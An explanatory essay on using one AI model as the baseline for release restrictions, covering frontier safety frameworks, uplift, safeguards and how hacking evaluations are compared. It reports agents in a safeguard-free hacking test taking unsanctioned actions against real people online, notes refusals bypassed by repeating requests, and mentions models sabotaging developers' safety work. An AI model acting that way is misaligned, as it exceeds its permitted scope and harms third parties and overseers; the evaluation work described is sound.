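# Using One AI Model as the Baseline for Judging Whether Others Are Too Dangerous to Release

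## How decisions to release AI models are made

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that a source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability, a comparison with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April only to selected institutions. A decision made on that basis depends on which model is used as the baseline and on how anyone established that the new model is comparably capable. It also relies on the assumption that the same release decision is right for both models, even though they may have different safeguards and users.

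Developers make most decisions about releasing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A developer tests its model, works out what harm the model's abilities could lead to, adds protections and then chooses how widely to offer the model. Governments used to take part mainly by testing models, but in 2026 the US government also began to issue requests and orders.

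### Capability evaluations, threat models and uplift

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to get its best work out of it. In a hacking evaluation, for example, the model may have to find an unknown flaw in a program and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Fortune (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the three versions of GPT-5.6, did not get as far as a working exploit in OpenAI's testing.

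Developers concentrate on abilities that could do damage on a very large scale. Besides hacking, they test whether a model can help people make chemical or biological weapons, and whether it can do the work of AI researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes automated research on the grounds that it could speed up AI progress so much that every other danger arrives very quickly. The policy also covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model that is able to sabotage its developer's work may never do so, so testers need evidence of its propensity, meaning what it tends to do, as well as its ability.

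An evaluation score is of little use for judging danger without a threat model, which is an account of how the ability being tested would lead to harm. A threat model covers who would misuse the AI (or how the AI itself would go wrong), what steps lead to the damage, and which of those steps the AI affects. Anthropic's policy has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known kind of weapon. The other concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs that wants to make a new kind, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Such a team is held back by a shortage of world-class specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. An AI that guides a beginner through known steps could be of no use to the team, so the two threat models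 require different tests.

Both depend on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated alternative. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine alone, and 25 of 100 complete it with a new model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the comparison group can also use last year's models and 22 of 100 succeed, the uplift falls to 3 points, even though the new model has not changed. Anthropic's policy addresses this in a footnote to its threshold for new weapons, where it suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date like this, measured uplift would tend to shrink each year as other models improved.

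### Thresholds

A threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has said it will take further steps, such as adding protections or holding the model back. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach Critical, the company's top level for hacking. A model qualifies if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise new attack strategies against well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The definition does not compare the model with any other. The government asked for limits on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level below Critical, at High.

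Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible main cause. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling it means making two years of progress in one. For example, if developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

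Applying this threshold still requires much judgment. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two Anthropic documents from November 2026. In an amended prospectus for investors, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and safety) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. A claim that a model "is over the threshold" is therefore unclear unless readers know which part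 of the rule the developer applied.

### Safeguards and the risk that remains

A model's capability is what it can do, while its risk is how likely and how severe harm would be when people use it under particular conditions. Safeguards account for much of the difference between the two. Anthropic (2026) has described its safeguards as four layers. Access controls determine who may use a model and with which restrictions. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models, screen requests and answers for dangerous content as they appear. Slower monitoring then examines conversations in more depth, and a response team repairs the defenses after someone finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past them.

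In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that whether anyone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. On this view, two models with the same test scores can carry quite different risks. Anthropic relied on that reasoning when it built Fable 5, which Tom's Hardware describes as a watered-down version of Mythos with built-in protections. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, but the US government did not accept that it was safer.

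Safeguards also have to be switched on to reduce risk. Anthropic introduced classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on its contractors' chats, which numbered 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A list of safeguards is therefore weak evidence about risk unless someone has checked where they apply and how well they work, though the gap does not show that anyone misused the model. OpenAI did some of this checking for GPT-5.6. Fortune reported that the company had used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack its own system in search of weaknesses, and that two more weeks of human testing would follow before launch.

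### Release options, from closed to open

The most closed option is to use a model only inside the company that developed it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2, apparently stronger than the best Mythos model, and said it did not plan to release it. Internal use keeps a model away from outside attackers unless someone steals it, but does little about misalignment. Anthropic's policy describes AI companies themselves as the most likely place for that danger in the near term, because a model used there could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety.

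Developers can also slow down at an earlier stage. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) described the same announcement as a pause in general release. The two accounts describe different measures, since a company that only stops releasing models can keep using the ones it has.

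A wider option is to release the model to selected partners. The developer knows who the users are and can add or remove them one at a time. GPT-5.6 began this way, as a preview for about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

General access with safeguards opens the model to anyone who signs up. GPT-5.6 reached this stage on July 9, 2026, about two weeks after its preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves, stay on machines the developer controls, so the model is called closed-weight. The developer can tighten the safeguards, close an account or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after a directive from the US Commerce Department. Withdrawal stops further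 use of the model, but users keep any exploits they have already obtained.

The most open option is to publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and they can run it without classifiers or account checks. The developer cannot see what they do or recall the copies, so this is the only one of the four options that cannot be reversed. A developer that has been too cautious with a closed model can still open it up later.

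### Developers' safety frameworks

Most leading developers have written frameworks for making these decisions. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023 and had counted twelve published frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines such a framework as a protocol for keeping the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI at an acceptable level. In a typical framework, the company names the dangerous capabilities, explains how it will look for them, sets out the protections a model needs once it has them, and assigns the final decision to someone.

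GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will determine the pace of development. The drawback of the change is that crossing a threshold no longer automatically leads to a fixed response.

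Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its list of versions on December 2. It requires a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after safeguards and on whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve it. The policy's threshold table has no entry for hacking, although Mythos Preview became the yardstick for that ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, illustrates the reasoning used in practice. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, beginning with the claim that the models are unlikely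 to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic rated the resulting risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. In August 2026 OpenAI applied it to Astra, a model still in development, and concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking, though it had not shown that Astra reached that level. In response, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), slowed the model's release.

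Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protections. It commits the company to watch for these levels and plan protections in advance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, considers it an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. The same objection applies to some degree to all three companies, since each wrote its own thresholds and decides when a model has reached them.

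### Governments and public testing bodies

In the United States, the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before the government lifted limits on the model in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to set up voluntary testing of new models before release, but they had not finished the standards when the GPT-5.6 request came. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI.

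The European Union regulates AI through its AI Act and an accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can sign. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices match the Code and California's law. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute partners with developers, as OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

In the same paper, OpenAI proposed that the most capable models undergo a mandatory evaluation at CAISI before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend protections, but developers would still decide whether to release their models. OpenAI published the proposal on June 2, about three weeks before the White House asked it to hold back GPT-5.6.

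## What it means to use one model as a baseline

A rule that uses one model as a baseline for another has several parts. M is the candidate, the model awaiting a decision, and R is the reference model. The rule also needs a domain d, such as hacking, a measure of capability S, a margin m and a consequence K. In a rule that restricts models about as capable as R, they fit together like this:

If S(M, d) ≥ S(R, d) − m, then K applies to M.

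S(M, d) is M's score in the domain, and S(R, d) is R's score on the same tests. Suppose R completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks, the margin is 5 tasks, and the consequence is release to approved partners only. The restriction applies to any model that completes at least 55 tasks. Without the margin, a model that completed 59 would be exempt, even though a one-task difference could easily be luck. This kind of rule is called a reference-based threshold.

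The domain can be hard to define. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 in June 2026, it distinguished finding and exploiting software flaws from the wider work of a cyberattack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. If M is better than R at finding flaws but worse at moving through a network, whether it matches R in "hacking" depends on how much weight each skill is given.

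The measure has to specify who is using the model, and with what tools, time and money. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes industry thresholds for leaving it unclear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A model may match R when an expert uses it but be far behind R when a novice does.

Talk of "Mythos-level" models usually leaves these choices open. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino warn that it is only a matter of time before US adversaries have "Mythos-level capabilities". The phrase names a reference model and, in context, suggests a domain, but it specifies no test or margin. That is enough for a warning, but if a release rule used the same words, two officials could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

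### Four uses of a reference model

The rule above restricts M because it matches R, a restricted reference model that a developer or government considers too dangerous for general release. The reasoning is that if R's ability makes general release too dangerous, the same ability in M does too. This holds only if other conditions are the same, including the safeguards, the users and the state of the defenses. If defenders have spent six months using R to fix their software, an equally capable M may do less damage than R would have done if released at the start.

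A model that scores lower than R may still be dangerous. R's score shows that the danger begins at or below that score, but not how far below. If R completes 80 tasks and the danger begins at 50, a model that completes 65 is dangerous, though much weaker than R. This could easily happen, because developers can only test models they have trained, and a new generation may score well above the point where the danger begins.

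The EU's Code of Practice uses the term "safe reference model" for a model whose risk was acceptable. Comparing M with such a model, R, serves to clear M. If S(M, d) ≤ S(R, d), M can go ahead with less testing. If M scores higher than R, that alone doesn't make it dangerous, but its developer has to assess it directly.

Clearing a model also takes more evidence than restricting one. Matching R in a single dangerous domain can justify a restriction, but a model should qualify for less testing only if it does not exceed R in any domain that matters. Even then, capability scores do not measure how a model is inclined to behave, and a weaker model could be more inclined to deceive its users than a stronger one.

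Suppose a safe reference model completes 30 tasks and a restricted one completes 80. A new model completes 55. It falls between the two, so neither comparison settles whether to release it. Danger could begin at 35 tasks or at 75. Someone has to work out what the new model would allow people to do.

A comparison with an availability baseline measures how much M adds to the tools people already have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's version, which considers a model's "marginal capability uplift" over available tools and information, including open-weight models. If B is the best of those alternatives, the comparison measures S(M, d) − S(B, d). A small difference suggests that releasing M would add little risk, but people may already be able to do a great deal of harm with B. A large difference does not prove that M is dangerous, since M could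 be far better than B and still fall well short of a working attack.

Developers also use reference models to decide when to test again. If L is the last model a developer tested fully, new tests begin when S(M, d) ≥ S(L, d) + m. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set an unusually exact margin. It required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model met that definition if its results on automated tests in risky domains reflected at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also met the definition after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation, the techniques that bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic used calendar time for the second criterion because it couldn't measure those improvements precisely. If a model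 met neither criterion, the policy required no further testing, though a senior official could still order it.

It matters that L was the last model tested rather than the last model released. Suppose a company releases three models in a row, each with twice the effective compute of the one before. The first has 2 times the effective compute of the last tested model and the second has 4 times, so the second gets a full assessment. If the company compared each model only with its predecessor, it would find a doubling each time, and none of the models would trigger a test.

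Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a looser trigger. The company must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. The policy does not quantify "significantly". This kind of trigger only marks when evidence about older models is too old to rely on, and does not establish whether M is dangerous.

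### Fixed thresholds and comparisons with human experts

A fixed threshold describes a capability or a level of harm without naming another model. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for hacking, one step below Critical, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", such as by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking depends on how much extra harm the model would be expected to cause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. It also notes that Google DeepMind compares the outcome with a world without generative AI. No particular model serves as R in that comparison, so the threshold doesn't change when a competitor releases a stronger model.

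Fixed thresholds can be hard to apply because someone has to decide what counts as a "reasonably" well-defended target, and testers may disagree about whether a simulated network is close enough to a real one. Testers can run a new model and the reference model on the same tasks and compare their scores, even if they can't agree on what a given score means in the real world.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as a proxy for risk, useful because it is easier to evaluate than risk itself. A reference-based threshold is convenient, but it adds a second proxy by using similarity to R to indicate a dangerous level of capability. It still depends on an earlier judgment that R was dangerous, or that it was safe, and comparing M with R cannot correct a mistake in that judgment. If a developer restricted R out of excessive caution, the threshold extends that caution to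 every model that matches R.

Another option is to compare models with people. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. As an early checkpoint, Anthropic looked at whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Human ability changes slowly, so a human baseline changes much less than one set by the latest AI model. It also relates directly to harm when a shortage of experts is what holds attackers back. The drawback is that a job consists of many different tasks, so a model can outperform the researcher at most of them and still be unable to do the job.

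In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its researcher threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than the company would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage because it had promised one for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5.

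In effect, Anthropic had added a comparison with a model because the comparison with a human had become too uncertain to rely on alone. "Clearly exceeding" is also vague, but the only consequence here was a report, and an unnecessary report does little harm. The same wording would cause more trouble in a rule that determined whether a company could sell its product.

According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, another weakness of comparing new models only with earlier AI, rather than with people or non-AI tools, is that developers may come to treat growing danger as normal progress. Each model can look like a modest step from the last, even when the series as a whole has gone from helping beginners with simple code to breaking into company networks.

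### "More powerful than GPT-4"

One of the best-known attempts to use a model as a baseline predates Mythos by three years. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released just over a week earlier. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

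In the notation above, R was GPT-4 and K was a pause in training. The letter specified no domain, measure or margin. It also applied to training rather than release, so a lab could not use the usual method of testing M and R side by side, because M would not have been trained yet.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute responded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) to the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. It wrote that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Elsewhere on the page, it described the letter as a call to pause training of models "larger than GPT-4".

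Computation has the advantage that a lab can estimate it before training starts. But once a regulator has chosen a number, the rule is a fixed threshold, and GPT-4 matters only as the source of that number. The institute did not propose a number, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4.

The leading labs did not pause. Because the letter named a particular model, its baseline stayed fixed as the field advanced. The same wording would now cover the flagship model of every leading developer, along with many smaller models, which is far more than the "very small pool of actors" the institute had in mind in 2023. The institute's approach has also changed. Its September 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement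 that development can be safe. The statement does not use any existing model as a baseline.

### "Today's most advanced models"

The British government took a different approach later in 2023, when deciding which systems to discuss at its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as very capable models that can do many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Its discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) as examples.

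"Today" could mean October 2023 or the day someone applies the definition. In the first case, the baseline is fixed, and the definition covers more models over time, as the pause letter's wording does. In the second, R changes with every major release, so a model can stop being frontier AI even though the model itself hasn't changed. A system that leads the field in January may be well behind by June because a competitor has released something better, but anyone who could use it for an attack in January still can.

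Later versions of the definition adopted the moving baseline. In May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK government. Its definition, as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is almost the same as the one from 2023 but refers to "the most advanced models" without the word "today's".

The original wording is also still in use. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* used it to describe the "covered frontier models" in the US government's review program, whose framework the administration had not made public. The think tank called frontier AI "a moving relative benchmark". *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, a November 2026 paper, lists the British wording as the "relative capability" definition, alongside others based on dangerous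 capabilities or the amount of computation used in training.

The British definition also lacks a margin. Read literally, it covers only models at least as good as the very best, which could at times be a single model. Other definitions express the margin as a period of time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Under the Forum's rule, R is in effect the best model that has been in wide use for at least a year.

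*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) measures the margin in training computation instead. In its example, a regulator identifies the largest model in existence at the start of a three-month period. Extra reporting requirements then apply to any model trained during those months with at least a tenth as much computation. If the largest model had taken 10²⁶ operations to train, the requirements would begin at 10²⁵. The baseline still changes, but only once every three months, so a developer knows what it is before starting a training run.

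A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which companies to watch, because regulators have limited staff and the newest models' abilities are the least understood. It works poorly as a test of danger, because an older model drops out of the category when better ones appear, even though its abilities haven't changed. If a restriction ended at that point, the older model would be freed while it was still just as useful to an attacker.

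### Three test cases

A simple formula for harm helps explain how two models can seem equal but pose different risks. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from one kind of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI to get the harm AI adds, then multiply that by a factor s, which depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be higher than 1 for open weights. The values they use for s are illustrative assumptions. A capability test mostly provides evidence about P, and two models with the same P can still differ in N and s.

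**M matches R in hacking but not in biology.** If R is restricted because of its hacking ability, the rule also applies to M, even though M is weaker in biology. But the comparison gives no reason to add restrictions on biology. Averaging scores across domains would hide the match in hacking. If R scores 80 in both domains, and M scores 80 in hacking and 40 in biology, M's average is only 60, compared with R's 80.

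People can make the opposite mistake with a label such as "Mythos-class" if they assume that a model which earned it for hacking is equally strong in everything else. Anthropic has kept hacking and biology separate in its plans for access to Fable 5. Selected biology researchers would be able to use the model without its biology safeguards, while the hacking safeguards stayed on. If R were a safe reference model for both domains, M would qualify for less testing only if it were no more capable than R in each of them.

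**M and R have the same weights but different safeguards.** For example, Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a single underlying model and lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5. If testers measure the underlying model, the two are equal by definition, and any rule based on capability treats them alike. Their results can differ widely when testers measure what a user can get from the finished product. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks when its classifiers blocked the answers, although those tests did not include attempts to get around the safeguards.

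The right measurement depends on the threat. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, so the measurement should be of the underlying model. For an ordinary customer, it should be of the finished product, including how well its safeguards withstand attack. In the harm formula, better safeguards mean a lower s. Rosen and Covino caution that existing evaluation methods cannot adequately measure how well safeguards work, so a regulator may have solid evidence that two models are equally capable but much weaker evidence that one is safer. A rule can allow for this by applying K to every model that matches R unless its developer shows that the safeguards are strong enough.

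**M matches R's success rate at a fiftieth of the cost.** Suppose an attempt to break into a system costs $5,000 with R and $100 with M, and has a 1 percent chance of success with either. An attacker with $50,000 can make 10 attempts with R or 500 with M. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, with R and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent, with M. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, but a large difference in price can still matter as much as a difference in skill.

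Whether M matches or exceeds R therefore depends on whether S measures success per attempt or success for a given budget. If R is a restricted reference model, M would face the restriction under both measures. But the choice matters a great deal if R is a safe reference model, because a per-attempt measure rates M as no more capable than R and qualifies it for less testing, even though the same attacker using M is almost certain to break in.

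A lower price can even make up for lower skill. If M succeeded in only 0.2 percent of attempts, a fifth of R's rate, 500 attempts would still give the attacker about a 63 percent chance of breaking in. Prices for frontier models fall quickly, though so far not by a factor of fifty at once. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 two months after Mythos Preview at less than half the price, and described it as comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases.

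## How to test whether one model is as capable as another

A reference-based threshold compares the score of a new model, M, with that of a reference model, R. The comparison is fair only if any difference in scores comes from the models themselves. But the scores also depend on which tasks testers choose, what software they use around each model, how much computation they allow per attempt and how many attempts they count. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models.

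### Keeping everything but the model the same

M and R should attempt the same tasks, even if testers have to leave some tasks out. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared new open-weight models with older closed ones on only 70 of its 96 short hacking tasks so that it could draw on earlier results.

The tasks should also be equally unfamiliar to both models. M is usually newer, so its training data may describe software flaws that nobody had published when R was trained. A benchmark built on those flaws would partly measure M's memory. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on an exploit benchmark but 39 percent on a version without historical vulnerabilities. Some of that drop may be because the replacement tasks were harder.

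A fair comparison also holds constant the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and repeated attempts. Different organizations may use different harnesses, so a table that combines their results can mislead. noze contrasts OpenAI's figure of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with an outside measurement of 63 percent. Whatever caused that gap, comparing OpenAI's figure with another model's independently measured score would be unfair.

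Testing every model with the same harness shows how they perform under equal conditions, but that harness may suit one model better than the others. An attacker will also look for whatever harness works best with the model at hand. A careful comparison would therefore include a second round, in which testers put the same effort into building a good harness for each model.

Testers also have to set a token budget, which limits how long a model can work on a problem. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones. They found that larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including hacking, and that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. A small budget can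 therefore hide more of M's ability than of R's, and two models that score the same at 2 million tokens may score very differently at 50 million.

AISI accepts this problem in one of its own measures, which tracks the length of hacking task that models can complete. It allows models only 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this cap understates what they can do. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the measure. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting performance over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. The upper end of the curve indicates what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and the lower end indicates what an attacker with little money could.

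Giving two models the same number of tokens does not mean spending the same amount of money on them. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, as saying that cheaper models given more time can "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". He added that this had not worked six months earlier, when such models tended to get lost on long tasks.

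The number of attempts per task also affects the comparison. Evaluators often report "pass@k", which AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks a model solved at least once in k tries. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task on each independent try, its expected pass@1 is 20 percent and its expected pass@16 is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97 percent. Comparing one developer's pass@16 with another's pass@1 could therefore make two identical models look very different.

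Whether the model gets feedback on its answers also matters. In half of the runs on their five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. In the other half, they only acknowledged the answer. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, but the value of feedback varied. Feedback is often realistic for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked.

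To compare what the underlying models can do, testers should switch off the safeguards on both. If the safeguards stay on for M alone, its refusals will look like a lack of skill. In a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) switched off the safeguards on closed American models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. AISI also got occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it overcame by repeating the request.

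Testing models without safeguards is also risky. In 10 of AISI's 122 runs of one hacking challenge, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking classifiers disabled. A fair test of dangerous models therefore needs a secure environment as well as equal conditions.

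Elicitation is the hardest condition to equalize. A developer knows its own model's quirks and can spend weeks tuning prompts and tools, while an outside tester may have a few days. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models it tested and says this probably led it to underestimate them slightly. Someone who wants M cleared also has little reason to work hard to bring out its best performance. A partial remedy is to set the staff hours and computing budget in advance and make them the same for both models.

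If testers underestimate the model being judged (M), they may release a model that the rule was meant to stop. Underestimating the baseline model (R) sets the bar too low and holds back models that could have been released. When testers can't make conditions fully equal, it is safer to give M the better conditions.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The best-known test for comparing other models with Claude Mythos Preview is AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens.

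AISI first published results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs, and that it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access, but did not conclude that it could break into well-defended ones. The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms.

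AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, saved later in training. It completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. It also completed AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, so whether it had matched "Mythos Preview" depended on the checkpoint. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes part of the public disagreement about the two models to confusion over the checkpoints, and says that Anthropic's partners received the stronger one. A rule that names a reference model should specify the exact version.

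By July, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the attack, according to the joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The two most reliable completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 runs, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Mythos 5. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once.

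| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Most reliable model by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

### How many runs a comparison needs

The intervals in the table are wide because 10 runs contain little information. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in three of its 10 runs, which gives a 95 percent interval from about 7 to 65 percent. If its true success rate were 7 percent, it would still have about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding three or more times. If its true rate were 65 percent, it would have about the same chance of succeeding three or fewer times.

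The difference between 3 and 6 successes could also be luck. If two equally good checkpoints had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance alone would split those nine at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37 percent of the time. AISI has other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, including the first completion of "Cooling Tower", but these 20 runs alone are not enough to show it.

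Small samples are more likely to detect a difference in capability when it is large. If Kimi K3 and the model with seven successes were equally capable, a split as uneven as 1 success versus 7 would occur only about 2 percent of the time.

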